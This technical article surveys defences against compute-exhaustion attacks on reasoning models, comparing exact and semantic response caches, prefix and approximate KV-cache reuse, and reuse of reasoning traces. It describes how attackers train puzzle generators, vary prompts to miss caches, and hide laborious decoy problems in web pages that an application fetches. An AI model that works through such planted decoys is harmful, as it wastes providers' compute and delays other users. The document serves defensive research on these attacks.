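# Defences against compute-exhaustion attacks on reasoning models: response caching, KV-cache reuse and shorter reasoning

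## Returning stored answers to repeated and similar prompts

A response cache stores a model's finished answers and returns them when the same prompts arrive again, so the provider doesn't have to generate a long answer twice. This makes it a possible defence against prompts written to waste a provider's compute. Apart from refusing a request, caching is the only defence that avoids all the computation of answering a repeated attack prompt. Limiting the length of responses or training the model to reason more briefly only reduces that computation.

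The saving is large because of where the cost sits. A reasoning model is a language model that writes a chain of intermediate reasoning, its reasoning trace, before it answers, and a compute-exhaustion attack is an input made to lengthen that trace. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, trained a model to write short puzzles for this purpose. They approximate the cost of a request as

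C ≈ κ(L_in + L_rp + L_out),

where L_in, L_rp and L_out count the tokens of the prompt, the reasoning trace and the answer, and κ is the cost of one token. The puzzles written under a limit of 128 tokens averaged about 60 tokens, and the ten target models produced 17,096 tokens on average in reply. The prompt thus makes up about a third of one per cent of the tokens. The rest is decode, the phase in which the model generates one token at a time, and a response-cache hit skips all of it. The hit also skips prefill, the phase before decode in which the model processes the whole prompt in parallel.

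Liu and colleagues mention caching as a defence against replayed prompts but did not test it. Their cache keeps the model's attention states for the prompt, which saves the provider only the prefill computation. Storing answers goes further, because reusing one also avoids generating a response. None of the hit rates reported below comes from attack traffic, so any conclusions about attacks are inferences.

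### Identical prompts

The simplest response cache returns a stored answer only when a new request matches an earlier one character for character. The service builds a key from everything that could change the answer: the user's text, the application's standing instructions, earlier turns of the conversation, attached documents, the model version, and the reasoning setting. It then hashes the key and looks up the hash in a table. If the operator leaves one of these inputs out of the key, the cache will eventually return one application's answer to another application's customer.

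A good hash function changes its whole output when a single character of the input changes. Cryptographers call this the avalanche effect, and *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, a paper on collisions between cache keys, treats it as the property that keeps different prompts from sharing a key. It also lets an attacker miss the cache easily, since adding a space or a full stop changes the key and makes the model run again. Even users who aren't trying to evade the cache rarely repeat a prompt exactly. *SemanticALLI* (2026) reports no exact hits in a test of 500 prompts.

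Normalising the text before hashing lets the cache match some prompts that differ only slightly. The service can ignore letter case, collapse runs of spaces and convert look-alike characters to one form. These steps remove only the simplest variations, so a prompt with a synonym or a changed number still won't match. They can also erase meaningful differences in the technical questions that people bring to reasoning models. Indentation matters in a Python program, and *n* and *N* may be different quantities in a mathematics problem.

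Timing matters more for attack prompts than for ordinary ones because attack prompts take longer to run, and the cache has no answer to return until the first run finishes. Liu and colleagues timed seven prompts of increasing strength on a server with eight A100 processors, and the model took from 23 to 191 seconds to finish each one. An attacker who sends the same prompt from fifty accounts at once therefore gets fifty full runs. An exact cache does little against such a burst unless the service also merges identical requests that arrive while the first is still running, so that the later ones wait and receive the same answer. None of the caching papers cited here measures the effect of merging.

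Many attack prompts also never produce an answer. On NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano, the puzzles from the 128-token setting led the model to generate 32,530 tokens on average, against a limit of 32,768. A cache that admits only finished answers stores nothing for such a prompt, so the model runs to the limit again each time the prompt is repeated. To prevent this, the operator has to cache the failure too, as a short notice that the model reached its token limit. An honest user who retries hoping for an answer will then get the same notice, so these entries should expire quickly.

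Ordinary entries need one too, because answers go out of date and some should never be shared between users. For example, the correct reply to "when does my subscription renew" depends on who is asking. *A Three-Layer Caching Architecture for Low-Latency LLM Web Search* (2026) describes a system that keeps answers for five minutes and never shares them between sessions. *Local-Splitter* (2026), a study of coding assistants, separates entries by workspace, lets them expire so that answers are not kept after the code they describe has changed, and offers a "do not cache" flag for sensitive prompts.

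Separating caches this way protects users but weakens the defence. Liu and colleagues assume an attacker who holds several subscriptions and spreads the prompts across them. If every account has its own cache, the model has to solve the same puzzle once per account. With a cache shared by all users, it would solve the puzzle only once, but the cache could leak information through response times and let strangers plant answers. A section below covers both risks.

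### Similar prompts

Semantic caching matches prompts by meaning instead of requiring an exact match. Schroeder, Desai and colleagues (2025) describe the steps in *vCache*. An embedding model turns the incoming prompt *x* into a list of numbers, the vector E(x). Texts with similar meanings have vectors that lie close together. The cache finds the stored vector nearest to E(x), which belongs to an earlier prompt nn(x), and computes the similarity s(x) of the two vectors, usually the cosine of the angle between them. If s(x) is at least a threshold *t*, the cache returns the stored answer to nn(x). Otherwise, the model generates a new answer, and the cache stores it with E(x).

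GPTCache, an open-source library from 2023, used one fixed similarity threshold for every prompt, and most commercial products followed it. AWS Bedrock, Microsoft Azure and Alibaba's Higress all offer semantic caching (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, *Similarity Is Not Validity*, 2026). A provider could therefore try the technique against attacks without building it from scratch.

A high similarity threshold makes the cache miss near-duplicates, which are prompts that differ from a stored one in a few words and would have had the same answer. Lowering the threshold catches more of these but also produces more false hits, in which the user receives the answer to a different question.

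Puzzles make the second error hard to avoid. Suppose someone asks in how many ways one can colour the vertices of an octahedron with three colours, counting two colourings as one if a rotation turns the first into the second. The solution averages, over the 24 rotations of the octahedron, the number of colourings that each rotation leaves unchanged. For *k* available colours this gives

(k⁶ + 3k⁴ + 12k³ + 8k²) / 24,

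which is 57 for three colours. Replace "three" by "four" and the answer is 240. The two questions differ by one word out of thirty or so, and an embedding model, whose job is to place texts on the same subject close together, will probably put them nearer to each other than to a loose paraphrase of either.

Zhang and colleagues generalise the problem to any stored answer that is right for one new prompt and wrong for another. If the second prompt is at least as similar to the stored prompt as the first, every similarity threshold that admits the first also admits the second. They add that an extra constraint often changes the required answer but barely changes the embedding. An embedding compresses the text, and no way of comparing two embeddings can restore a detail that both have lost.

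For the defence, the two errors harm different people. An attacker who sends the four-colour puzzle and gets back "57" loses nothing, and the provider saves a long computation. A student who sends the same puzzle and wants the answer is harmed by the false hit. This rules out a looser threshold for prompts that look like puzzles, because the honest prompts closest to attack puzzles are hard mathematics and logic questions, which people choose reasoning models to answer.

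### Measured hits and errors

Two studies from late 2026 measured this trade-off on the same two public request streams: chat prompts from the LmArena website, supplemented with machine-written paraphrases, and real queries from a search log. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (Xin and Abouelseoud, 2026) replayed about 210,000 requests through several kinds of cache. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (Cui, Ma and Tang, 2026) compared caches designed to keep wrong answers below a chosen share of all requests, δ. In the table, vCache and Surplus are error-limiting caches of this kind.

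| Cache and setting | Measured by | Chat prompts: hits (wrong answers) | Search queries: hits (wrong answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold 0.80 | Xin and Abouelseoud | 99.7% (11.4%) | 85.6% (34.3%) |
| Fixed threshold 0.97 | Xin and Abouelseoud | 72.8% (5.16%) | 28.1% (4.66%) |
| Fixed threshold 0.99 | Xin and Abouelseoud | 36.1% (2.68%) | 10.9% (1.37%) |
| vCache, δ = 1% | Xin and Abouelseoud | 1.2% (0.02%) | 0.8% (0.12%) |
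| vCache, δ = 1% | Cui and colleagues | 16.4% (under 1%) | 3.5% (under 1%) |
| Surplus, δ = 1% | Cui and colleagues | 25.5% (under 1%) | 6.9% (under 1%) |

The percentages in brackets are shares of all requests, so they understate how often a cache hit is wrong. At a threshold of 0.97, one in six hits on search queries was wrong. On chat prompts, raising the threshold from 0.97 to 0.99 halved the number of hits but left about 7% of them wrong, which suggests that beyond a certain point a stricter threshold reduces hits without making them more accurate.

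The labels behind these numbers are unreliable. Xin and Abouelseoud had people check a sample blind and concluded that the benchmarks overstate the error at high similarity. Cui and colleagues found that the labels on search queries accepted more matches than their human reviewers did, which would understate the error. The hit rate for the chat stream also needs careful reading, because filling a stream with paraphrases produces a high hit rate. In the search log, 30% of the queries had no counterpart anywhere in the stream, so no cache could have answered them.

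A cache can return more stored answers at the same error rate if it checks each doubtful match before serving it. Xin and Abouelseoud accepted matches with a similarity above 0.97 and sent those in a range below that to a second, small model, which read the new prompt and the stored answer together and scored whether the answer fitted the prompt. With a perfect checker, simulated from the labels, the hit rate rose by about 21 percentage points on chat prompts and 28 on search queries at equal error. An off-the-shelf checker raised it by 0.9 to 3.1 points on chat prompts but made results worse on search queries, where it ranked the doubtful matches less accurately than plain similarity did. Training the checker on examples from each stream of prompts helped in every case, with gains of up to 6.9 points on chat prompts and 2.3 on search queries.

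Little of this is likely to carry over to attack puzzles. A small relevance model can learn that instructions for cancelling a subscription do not answer a question about pausing one. But it would have to solve the puzzle to detect that 57 is the wrong answer for four colours, and the cache is meant to avoid that computation.

### Caches that promise an error rate

vCache, the system of Schroeder and colleagues, gives up the single threshold. For each stored prompt it learns from experience how similar a newcomer must be before the old answer fits, and it lets the operator set the tolerated error δ in advance. Let *p* be the estimated probability that the stored answer is right, and let the cache call the model anyway with probability *e*. If it calls the model, the reply counts as correct by definition. The overall chance of a correct reply is then e + (1 − e)p, and requiring this to be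 at least 1 − δ gives

e ≥ 1 − δ / (1 − p).

With δ at 1% and a stored answer that is 95% likely to be right, *e* must be at least 0.8, so the cache runs the model four times out of five. At 98%, the cache runs the model half the time, and at 99% or above it can return the stored answer without running the model. Because vCache estimates *p* from only a few observations, it uses a pessimistic value, which raises *e* further.

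In their own tests, Schroeder and colleagues found that vCache kept within its limits and reached up to 12.5 times the hit rate of the fixed-threshold baselines. Later work found fewer hits. The two measurements in the table differ by a factor of more than ten on chat prompts at the same δ, probably because the tests used different rules for adding entries to the cache. Xin and Abouelseoud inserted every request, which spread the paraphrases of one question over many entries, and few entries gathered enough data to be useful. The published vCache algorithm adds an entry only when the nearest stored answer has proved wrong, which keeps paraphrases together.

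*Many Steps into One* (2026), a paper on memory for AI agents, reports another range of hit rates for a vCache-style cache, 6 to 26% for δ between 1 and 5%. Without the pessimistic margin, the hit rate rose to about 85%, but accuracy fell below that of the model running live, and between 100 and 536 of every 10,000 answers were out of date. The paper also notes that the guarantee limits only disagreement with the model, whether or not the model is right. In those tests, 62 to 92% of hits were wrong against the reference answers, because the model was wrong about that often.

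Two newer designs get more hits. *MVR-cache* (2026) compares prompts piece by piece, using several vectors for each, and reports hit rates up to 37% higher within the same error limit. Cui and colleagues found a much smaller gain when they ran it on the full search stream at δ = 1%, where it served 3.17% of queries against 3.01% for the version of vCache in MVR-cache's own code. Their own system, Surplus, pools evidence across all paraphrases of a question and uses the error allowance on whichever matches look safest. It stayed within the limit in all fifteen of their test conditions and served 40% more hits than vCache on the streams in random order.

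Attackers can exploit weaknesses in caches of this type that the designers had no reason to consider. vCache does not return an entry's stored answer until it has four labelled comparisons for that entry, and each comparison requires a full run of the model. Including the run that created the entry, the model runs five times on variants of one puzzle before the cache saves a run. At 17,096 tokens per run, that is about 85,000 tokens. If the runs reach the token limit without an answer, there may be nothing to compare, and the entry may never become usable.

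The guarantee also assumes that queries are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, which an attacker who chooses the queries can violate. Even without an attacker, Cui and colleagues saw vCache exceed its limit by 43% in one run on a stream whose topics shifted over time. Surplus copes better with change because it continually sends a random share of would-be hits to the model anyway and counts how often the stored answer was wrong. This gives an unbiased error estimate for any order of queries. However, each check of an attack prompt makes the model generate a full-length reasoning trace, so an attacker can still use these checks to waste a small amount of compute.

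Lookup adds little delay in any of these systems. In Xin and Abouelseoud's set-up, an exhaustive search through up to 20,000 stored vectors took about 3 milliseconds per query, and an index makes this much faster. Their checking model took about 33 milliseconds per call, or 9 to 19 milliseconds when averaged over all requests. The delay affects every user, but it is tiny compared with a three-minute reasoning trace.

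A cache can reduce the mean delay by a larger percentage than the share of requests it answers. Cui and colleagues sent 2,000 chat prompts to a model on a single graphics card, slightly faster than it could serve them. Surplus answered 483 of them, or 24%, and the mean delay fell by 32%. On an overloaded server, each request the cache answers also shortens the wait for everyone behind it in the queue. The effect should be stronger during an attack, when other users are waiting behind the attacker's puzzles.

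### How alike attack prompts are

Whether a semantic cache would stop an attack depends on how similar the attack prompts are to one another. While training their puzzle-writing model, Liu and colleagues noticed that it tended to settle on one successful puzzle and write it repeatedly. They saw that caching would blunt such an attack, so they added a diversity reward. The model wrote puzzles in groups of eight, and each puzzle received a higher reward the less similar it was to the other seven, as measured by the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

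Without the reward, the average similarity within a group was 1.00, 0.97 and 1.00 for puzzles with budgets of 128, 256 and 512 tokens. With the reward at full weight, it fell to 0.69, 0.45 and 0.47. At half weight, the 128-token puzzles stayed at 1.00, so the shortest prompts were the hardest to vary. They are also the most efficient for the attacker, with 287 tokens generated for each token sent, compared with 47 in the 512-token setting. An attacker who wants the most generated tokens per token sent may therefore have to accept more repetition, which would make caching slightly more effective.

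A cache looks for the single nearest stored prompt, so an average similarity of 0.97 or 0.47 does not show how many prompts it would catch. For example, eight puzzles could consist of four identical pairs, with a similarity of 0.38 between puzzles from different pairs. Each puzzle would then have a similarity of 1.00 to one other puzzle and 0.38 to the remaining six, for an average of 0.47. If the puzzles were sent one after another, four of the eight would hit even an exact-match cache. If all eight puzzles instead had a similarity of 0.47 to one another, the average would be the same, but there would be no hits at any sensible threshold.

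The published averages describe groups of eight prompts, whereas a provider's cache might hold a hundred thousand. The more prompts the cache holds, the closer the nearest one is likely to be to a new prompt. An attack that runs for weeks from one generator would probably start to produce prompts similar to ones it had already sent, but averages over eight can't show how soon that would happen.

The numbers also come from a single embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) shows how much similarity scores differ between models. With MiniLM, a small model, the typical query had a cosine similarity of about 0.55 to its nearest neighbour. With gte-base, the figure was 0.85, and 0.55 was below the average for two randomly chosen queries. A similarity of 0.69 could therefore indicate a close match in one system and unrelated prompts in another.

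Based on these figures, a semantic cache would catch nearly all the prompts from an attacker who made no effort to vary them, and where the similarity is 1.00, an exact cache with normalised text might do almost as well. The hit rate for deliberately varied prompts is unknown and probably low. An easy way to measure it would be to replay the generated puzzles in sequence through a standard cache and count the hits.

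### What a hit rate is worth

The effect of a given hit rate on the provider's bill is a matter of arithmetic. Let *a* be the share of compute that attack requests consume, and *h* the fraction of that compute that the cache avoids. Total compute falls by *ha*, and the attack's share of what remains is

a(1 − h) / (1 − ha).

Liu and colleagues simulated a server on which one request in ten was an attack and no answer could exceed 32,768 tokens. The attack requests took up 64.3% of the computing time. If a cache eliminated 70% of that time, total compute would fall by about 45% (0.7 × 64.3), and the attack would take up about 35% of what remained (19.3 of 55 parts). The 70% is an assumption, but it is close to the hit rate in the table for paraphrased chat prompts at a threshold of 0.97, where about 5% of all users got a wrong answer.

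With a hit rate of 25%, roughly what Surplus achieved on the same stream while keeping errors under 1%, total compute falls by 16% and the attack still takes 57% of the rest. To reduce the attack's share of compute to its share of requests, one in ten, the cache would have to stop 94% of the attack, because each prompt that gets past it uses so much compute. The calculation assumes that attack prompts are equally likely to hit the cache however much compute they use. If those that use the most reach the token limit and leave no answer to store, the real saving is smaller.

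### Answers prepared in advance

A provider can fill the cache before an attack by collecting prompts known to cause long reasoning, running each one once when demand is low, and storing the answers. Staff can write a two-line reply by hand for puzzles with no solution, which the instructions given to the ReasoningBomb generator explicitly allow.

Storing answers to known attack prompts in advance is cheap. Liu and colleagues generated 450 puzzles for their evaluation. At the average lengths they report, answering each puzzle once would take about 8 million tokens, or some $480 at the $60 per million output tokens that OpenAI charged for its o1 model in early 2025. Answers to public competition problems are also worth storing, since an attacker without the means to train a generator would likely start with such problems. The thirty problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest,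 drew an average of 11,926 tokens each, nearly two-thirds of what the best trained attack drew. Storing these answers does honest users no harm, since a student who asks the same question gets the right solution at once.

A list of prepared answers covers only known puzzles, and attackers can keep generating new ones. Liu and colleagues generate them with a small model of 8 billion parameters. Prepared answers therefore make attacks slightly harder for the least skilled attackers and don't hinder the others. They also depend on matching the whole prompt, so they fail when a known puzzle is embedded in a longer prompt.

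### Problems planted in pages

In an indirect attack, the compute-heavy problem arrives inside other content. In *OVERTHINK*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) hid decoys, irrelevant but laborious problems such as Sudokus, in web pages that an application fetches to answer its users' questions. When a user asks an innocent question, the model also works through the decoy, but its answer looks normal. In the worst case, the model generated 46 times as many reasoning tokens as it would have without the decoy.

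The model's input now has two parts, the user's question *q* and the fetched context *z*, and the operator must decide which of them goes into the cache key. If the key contains only the question, anyone who repeats another user's recent question receives the stored answer. The application does not need to read the page, so the decoy never reaches the model. But the stored answer also stays the same when the page is legitimately updated. FreshQA, one of the two question sets that Kumar and colleagues used, includes questions whose answers change over time, and for these the cache would return outdated answers. A question-only key fails completely on requests such as "summarise this document", where the same words refer to a different text each time.

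If the cache key is made from the question and the full context, any edit to the page produces a new key, so the cache returns an answer only for the text it was based on. However, inserting the decoy also produces a new key, so the model runs and solves the Sudoku. An attacker who controls the page can keep changing it, and each change makes the application run the model once more for every question that users ask. Changes to advertisements and timestamps cause the same cache misses without an attacker. Matching the context by similarity would tolerate these small changes, but it would also tolerate small factual changes, such as a new price, and so could return outdated answers.

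The web-search system in *A Three-Layer Caching Architecture for Low-Latency LLM Web Search* falls between the two. It matches questions by meaning, requires the same page address, ignores the page's content, and discards entries after five minutes. The system does not share entries among users. If an application did so under the same rules, a question asked a hundred times an hour about a poisoned page would trigger the decoy at most twelve times, 88% fewer than without the cache, and no answer would be more than five minutes old.

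Response caching only works for popular questions. *Many Steps into One* includes a test of a stricter cache that stored only verified answers to exactly repeated questions and deleted them when notified of a change. It served almost no stale answers, but it could answer only 13% of queries in a single step. If a hundred people each ask a different question about the same poisoned page, the model processes the decoy a hundred times, whichever cache key the application uses.

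## Reusing the KV cache and why it saves little against long reasoning

Serving systems for language models already keep another kind of cache, called the KV cache. As a model processes text, each layer computes a key and a value for every token, two lists of numbers that the layer uses when it processes later tokens. The server holds these in memory so that the model does not recompute them each time it generates a token. Prefix caching keeps them after a request finishes and reuses them when a new prompt begins with exactly the same tokens.

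Liu and colleagues suggested this form of caching as a defence against replayed attack prompts. It would save less than 1% of the computation on the prompts they generated, because the model still has to generate the whole reasoning trace and the answer.

### How prefix caching works

vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, a design page for the open-source serving engine vLLM, describes the procedure. The engine divides the KV cache into blocks that each hold a fixed number of tokens, such as 16. For every full block it computes a hash from the hash of the previous block, the tokens in the block, and anything else that affects the result, such as an attached image. Since each hash includes the one before it, a match on the fifth block means that the first four match too. When a request arrives, the engine hashes the prompt block by block, reuses the stored blocks up to the first miss, and runs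 prefill on the rest. SGLang, another serving engine, finds shared prefixes with a tree instead of hashes, as *QCFuse* (2026) notes.

In one of vLLM's examples, each block holds four tokens, and a 14-token prompt shares its first ten tokens with an earlier prompt. The engine reuses eight of them because the third block matches only partly. This reuse does not change the model's output. However, one extra token at the start of a prompt changes the hash of every block, so an attacker can avoid a match as easily as with an exact response cache.

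Another of vLLM's examples shows how prefix caching differs from storing answers. A client sends the same prompt twice, with settings that make the model produce the same text both times. On the second request, the engine reuses the first block of the prompt but generates every output token again, because it looks up only the tokens in the request, which don't include the answer.

### The saving on an attack prompt

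Liu and colleagues tested prompts from their 512-token setting on Qwen3-32B. The prompts averaged 375 tokens and the replies averaged 19,698, so the prompt made up 1.9% of all tokens. Its share of the computing time is even smaller, because the model processes prompt tokens in parallel during prefill.

Liu and colleagues also give the leading terms of the two costs. With L_gen for the reasoning trace and answer together, and *d* for the width of the model's internal vectors, they are

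C_prefill = O(L_in² d + L_in d²)

C_decode = O(L_gen L_in d + L_gen² d + L_gen d²).

Prefix caching removes only the first line. The second line keeps its prompt-dependent term, L_gen L_in d, because every generated token attends to every prompt token even when the prompt's states come from a cache.

LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports that, with inputs of 4,096 tokens, a node of NVIDIA H20 graphics cards running the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 processed 16,500 input tokens per second or generated 5,700 output tokens per second. The table uses those rates to convert token counts into time, both for the average lengths that Liu and colleagues measured on DeepSeek-R1 and for a day of DeepSeek's ordinary traffic.

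| Requests | Tokens in | Tokens out | Prefill time | Decode time | Prefill's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBomb, 128-token setting | 60 | 20,195 | 0.004 s | 3.54 s | 0.1% |
| ReasoningBomb, 512-token setting | 375 | 18,477 | 0.023 s | 3.24 s | 0.7% |
| AutoDoS, an older attack | 5,215 | 4,199 | 0.32 s | 0.74 s | 30% |
| DeepSeek's traffic, per 1,000 tokens out | 3,619 | 1,000 | 0.22 s | 0.18 s | 56% |

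These are seconds of a node's capacity, which is what the provider pays for. Faster hardware gives a similar result. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 52,300 input tokens and 22,300 output tokens per second on a node of H100 cards. At those rates, prefill takes 0.9% of the time for the 512-token setting. In the simulation where attack requests used 64.3% of a server's computing time, skipping prefill for all of them would therefore cut the total by about half a per cent.

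A user waits much longer than the node-seconds their request uses, because each node works on many requests at once. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) reports DeepSeek's own figure of 20 to 22 output tokens per second for each user. At that speed, the 18,477 tokens take about a quarter of an hour, whether or not the prompt is cached.

The fastest Qwen3-32B provider that Artificial Analysis lists took 1.09 seconds to produce the first token and then generated 150.5 tokens per second, with reasoning switched off. At that rate, 19,698 tokens take 131 seconds. The wait for the first token also includes network delay and queueing, but even if caching eliminated all of it, the request would finish less than 1% sooner.

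AutoDoS is the only attack in the table against which prefix caching would save much. Its prompts are about 5,200 tokens long, and DeepSeek-R1 generated fewer tokens than that in response, so caching would save almost a third of the computing time if the attacker replayed a prompt exactly. But an attacker gains little from a prompt that makes the model generate so few tokens for its length. Prefix caching saves least on the prompts with the highest amplification ratio, which is the number of tokens generated for each token sent.

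### Where prefix caching helps

Ordinary traffic, by contrast, has more input than output. In the 24 hours that Analytics Vidhya describes, DeepSeek's service processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens, and 56.3% of the input tokens were already in a KV cache on disk. At the H20 rates above, those cache hits would save about 31% of the node time needed without a cache.

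Such hits come from text that many requests share. An application puts the same system prompt, its standing instructions to the model, at the start of every request, and several people may ask questions about the same long report. Agents benefit most because they send their whole history back to the model at every step. If an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files and adds 1,000 tokens at each of 19 further steps, the model receives 390,000 input tokens in total, but with prefix caching it processes only 29,000 of them.

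Many reasoning models drop earlier reasoning traces from the conversation before the next step, so the new prompt stops matching the stored blocks at the point where the first trace began. The model card for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B hosted by FriendliAI describes an option to keep past reasoning in the history, which preserves the match. But if one of the agent's steps ran into a decoy, the 20,000 tokens of useless reasoning would also stay in the context, and every later token would attend to them.

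Prefix caching also depends on the order of the prompt. In *KV-Repurpose*, Ikeda, Miyashita and Deguchi (2026) replayed 2,500 requests about long documents, with the date and time in front of each document. When four in five requests carried their own timestamp, prefix caching found only 3.3% of the tokens in a 30 GB cache and 17.9% in a 1 TB cache. An application can avoid this problem by moving the timestamp to the end of the prompt.

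In an indirect attack, prefix caching lets the model skip rereading a poisoned page if the page comes before the user's question and hasn't been edited, but the model still solves the decoy. For a 5,000-token page, caching saves about 0.3 seconds of node time per question, while each 10,000 tokens of extra reasoning add 1.75 seconds.

### Reusing states after a near match

Liu and colleagues suggest that a service could also reuse KV states when prompts have "highly similar prefixes". It could attempt this by using embeddings to find the closest stored prompt, as a semantic cache does, and loading that prompt's KV states instead of its answer.

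Reuse is difficult because a token's KV states depend on the text before it. In the first layer, the key and value reflect only the token and its position. Attention then mixes in information from earlier tokens, so from the second layer on, they reflect the preceding text too. In the octahedron puzzle, suppose the stored prompt says "three colours" and the new one says "four colours". The states before the number are identical, and prefix caching can reuse their full blocks without any embedding. The later stored states were all computed with "three" in the preceding text, so from the second layer on they reflect the wrong number.

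The server can recompute those later states, which is ordinary prefill, or keep them and let the model work partly from the old question. If the server loads every state of the old prompt, the model will solve the puzzle for three colours. The provider then pays for a complete reasoning trace, and the user still gets a false hit.

Researchers have looked for something in between, mostly to speed up applications that assemble prompts from retrieved documents in varying order. In *CacheBlend*, Yao, Ray and colleagues (2024) compute each document's states separately, join them, and recompute the tokens, typically under 15%, whose states differ most from those a full prefill would produce. The first token arrived 2.2 to 3.3 times sooner than with full prefill, and they report no loss in answer quality.

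Joining the states without repair did worse. In one of their examples, the model had to compare two footballers' goal counts from separate documents, and it rambled without reaching the right answer. Ikeda and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model. Reuse without repair lowered its score from 0.80 to 0.50 on 2WikiMQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, but left it at 0.42 on questions about a single scientific paper.

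All of these methods reuse the states of identical text. *SemShareKV* (Zhao and Mastorakis, 2025) reuses states between prompts that are only similar. It finds the most similar stored prompt, matches each new token to the closest token in it, and rearranges the stored states to fit. It then recomputes every token in the first layer and, in later layers, the tokens that deviated most.

With 5,000-token inputs, the first token arrived up to 6.25 times sooner, and summaries were about as good as before. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 55 to 51 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where one changed word can change the answer. Every ReasoningBomb prompt is shorter than 700 tokens, and below that length the method gained little because matching the tokens took up the time it saved.

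Simply fetching stored states has a similar overhead. In *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?* (2026), reusing them produced the first token two to five times faster on long documents, but on a benchmark with shorter inputs, reuse was only 0.86 times as fast as recomputing them.

Most of this work measured only the time to the first token and the quality of short answers. Xie, Xie and colleagues tested the methods on long reasoning in *Fast to Start, Slow to Finish* (2026). They rebuilt eight published methods in one engine and ran them on four reasoning models, each with three sets of questions about long texts. With reasoning switched off, the stronger methods recovered 81 to 101% of the accuracy that unrepaired reuse had lost.

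With reasoning on, the methods that recomputed at most 20% of the tokens lost accuracy in nine to twelve of the twelve combinations and made the models generate more tokens in ten or eleven. When Xie and colleagues served two of the methods on an H20 card, requests used 1.37 to 3.59 times as many tokens as with full prefill. On one of three workloads, the first token came several times sooner, but requests took about twice as long to finish.

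The extra tokens came largely from checking. Xie and colleagues took reasoning a model had written with correct states and measured how likely the same model was to begin a sentence with "Wait" when given the damaged states. It was 1.7 to 6.4 times as likely as with the correct ones. The likelihood of words that carry an argument forward, such as "So" and "Therefore", changed much less.

Skipping prefill saves 0.7% of the computing time on a 375-token attack prompt, so the saving disappears if approximate reuse makes the reasoning trace even 1% longer. The smallest increase in trace length in the serving tests was 37%. Those tests used long documents, and the increase could be smaller on short puzzles, but the possible gain is so small that there is little reason to test this.

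Cache reuse looks more promising for long documents. Xie and colleagues combined parts of earlier methods. Their system computes each document's cache with a fixed Wikipedia passage in front of it, recomputes the 20% of tokens that the question attends to most, and shifts the others by the average change. At peak, it completed 1.6 to 2.5 times as many requests per second as full prefill. When it recomputed 40% of the tokens, it showed no clear loss of accuracy in any of the twelve combinations. An operator might use it to reduce the computation needed for ordinary document questions, but it would not stop the model from solving a decoy in one of the documents.

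### Keeping the reasoning trace

Since nearly all the compute goes into generating the reasoning trace, a provider might store that too. Storing it doesn't help with exact repeats, because returning the stored answer takes less compute than any use of the trace. The trace could help with near-duplicates, where the old answer is wrong but the method still applies. For example, the reasoning that gives 57 for three colours contains the formula that gives 240 for four.

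The simplest way to reuse an old trace is to put it into the new prompt as a worked example. Prefilling its 18,477 tokens takes about 1.1 seconds of node time on the H20 system, compared with 3.2 seconds to generate them. If the model adapted the example in a few hundred tokens, the request would take a little over a third of the original node time. *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tests this kind of retrieval, including with shorter, restructured traces, but as a way to raise accuracy rather than save tokens.

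*Retrieval-of-Thought* (Ahmed, Khan and colleagues, 2025) does aim to save tokens. It splits old reasoning traces into steps, links related steps in a graph, and assembles a short template from them to guide the model on a new problem. In both systems, the model still writes a new answer, and its own output determines how long it reasons. Neither system was designed for attack prompts, and a trace that hit the token limit without a solution may contain no method to reuse.

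A provider could also keep the KV states of the trace, which would save the one second of prefill as well. vLLM already stores generated blocks along with prompt blocks. If the trace follows a slightly different prompt, its stored states are no longer exact. *RelayCaching* (2026) found that when the preceding text changes, states computed during decode stay close to those from a fresh prefill, but the findings of Xie and colleagues suggest that even small differences may matter for a reasoning model.

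*CPU-ARC* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2026) turns the trace into a program. A language model reads the finished reasoning, identifies which parts of the question could vary, and writes code that solves the family of problems. Given a trace that counts the divisors of 196, for example, it would write a function that also counts the divisors of 144. The programs run mostly on an ordinary processor, with a small language model to extract values from the text. They matched leading models on mathematics and science problems at 16 to 291 times lower cost.

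This is the only approach here that could answer near-duplicates correctly and avoid nearly all the reasoning. But building a program costs 12 to 84 times as much as the original reasoning. If *B* is that multiple and each later use is *r* times cheaper than running the model, the program pays for itself after

n = B / (1 − 1/r)

uses. That is 13 uses in the best case (B = 12, r = 291) and 90 in the worst (B = 84, r = 16). An attacker who replays one puzzle with new numbers would pass this point quickly. An attacker who sends a new kind of puzzle each time never would, and a provider that built a program for every long trace would multiply the cost of the attack at least twelvefold. The provider should therefore wait until a family of puzzles has appeared many times, and have someone check that it has a solution at all.

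### Memory and eviction

KV states take far more space than text. For a model with ordinary attention, the number of bytes per token is

2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per value,

where the 2 stands for the key and the value. The KV heads are the parallel sets of keys and values in each layer, and the head dimension is the number of values in one key. A configuration file for Qwen3-32B on Hugging Face lists 64 layers and 8 KV heads. The head dimension is 128, and each value takes two bytes at 16-bit precision. This gives

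2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 262,144 bytes per token,

or 5.2 GB for 20,000 tokens. The states of a 375-token prompt take about 0.1 GB.

The model's weights take up roughly 65 GB at the same precision, so a graphics card with 80 GB has room for the states of only two such traces. Keeping the states for one trace from each of Liu and colleagues' 450 puzzles would take about 2.4 TB. The text of a 20,000-token trace takes about 80 KB, so it makes more sense to store the text and rerun prefill when needed.

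*ReasonCache* (2025) reduces KV-cache memory by sharing blocks between similar reasoning steps. In one example, 8 of 21 blocks had a close enough counterpart. The model still has to generate every step, so this saves memory without reducing the number of tokens.

Newer designs need much less memory per token. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, only 10 of the 40 layers use ordinary attention, with two KV heads each, so the model stores 20 sets of keys and values per token, compared with 512 in Qwen3-32B. Even if each set were twice as wide, a token would take about a thirteenth of the memory it takes in Qwen3-32B. The other 30 layers keep a state of fixed size.

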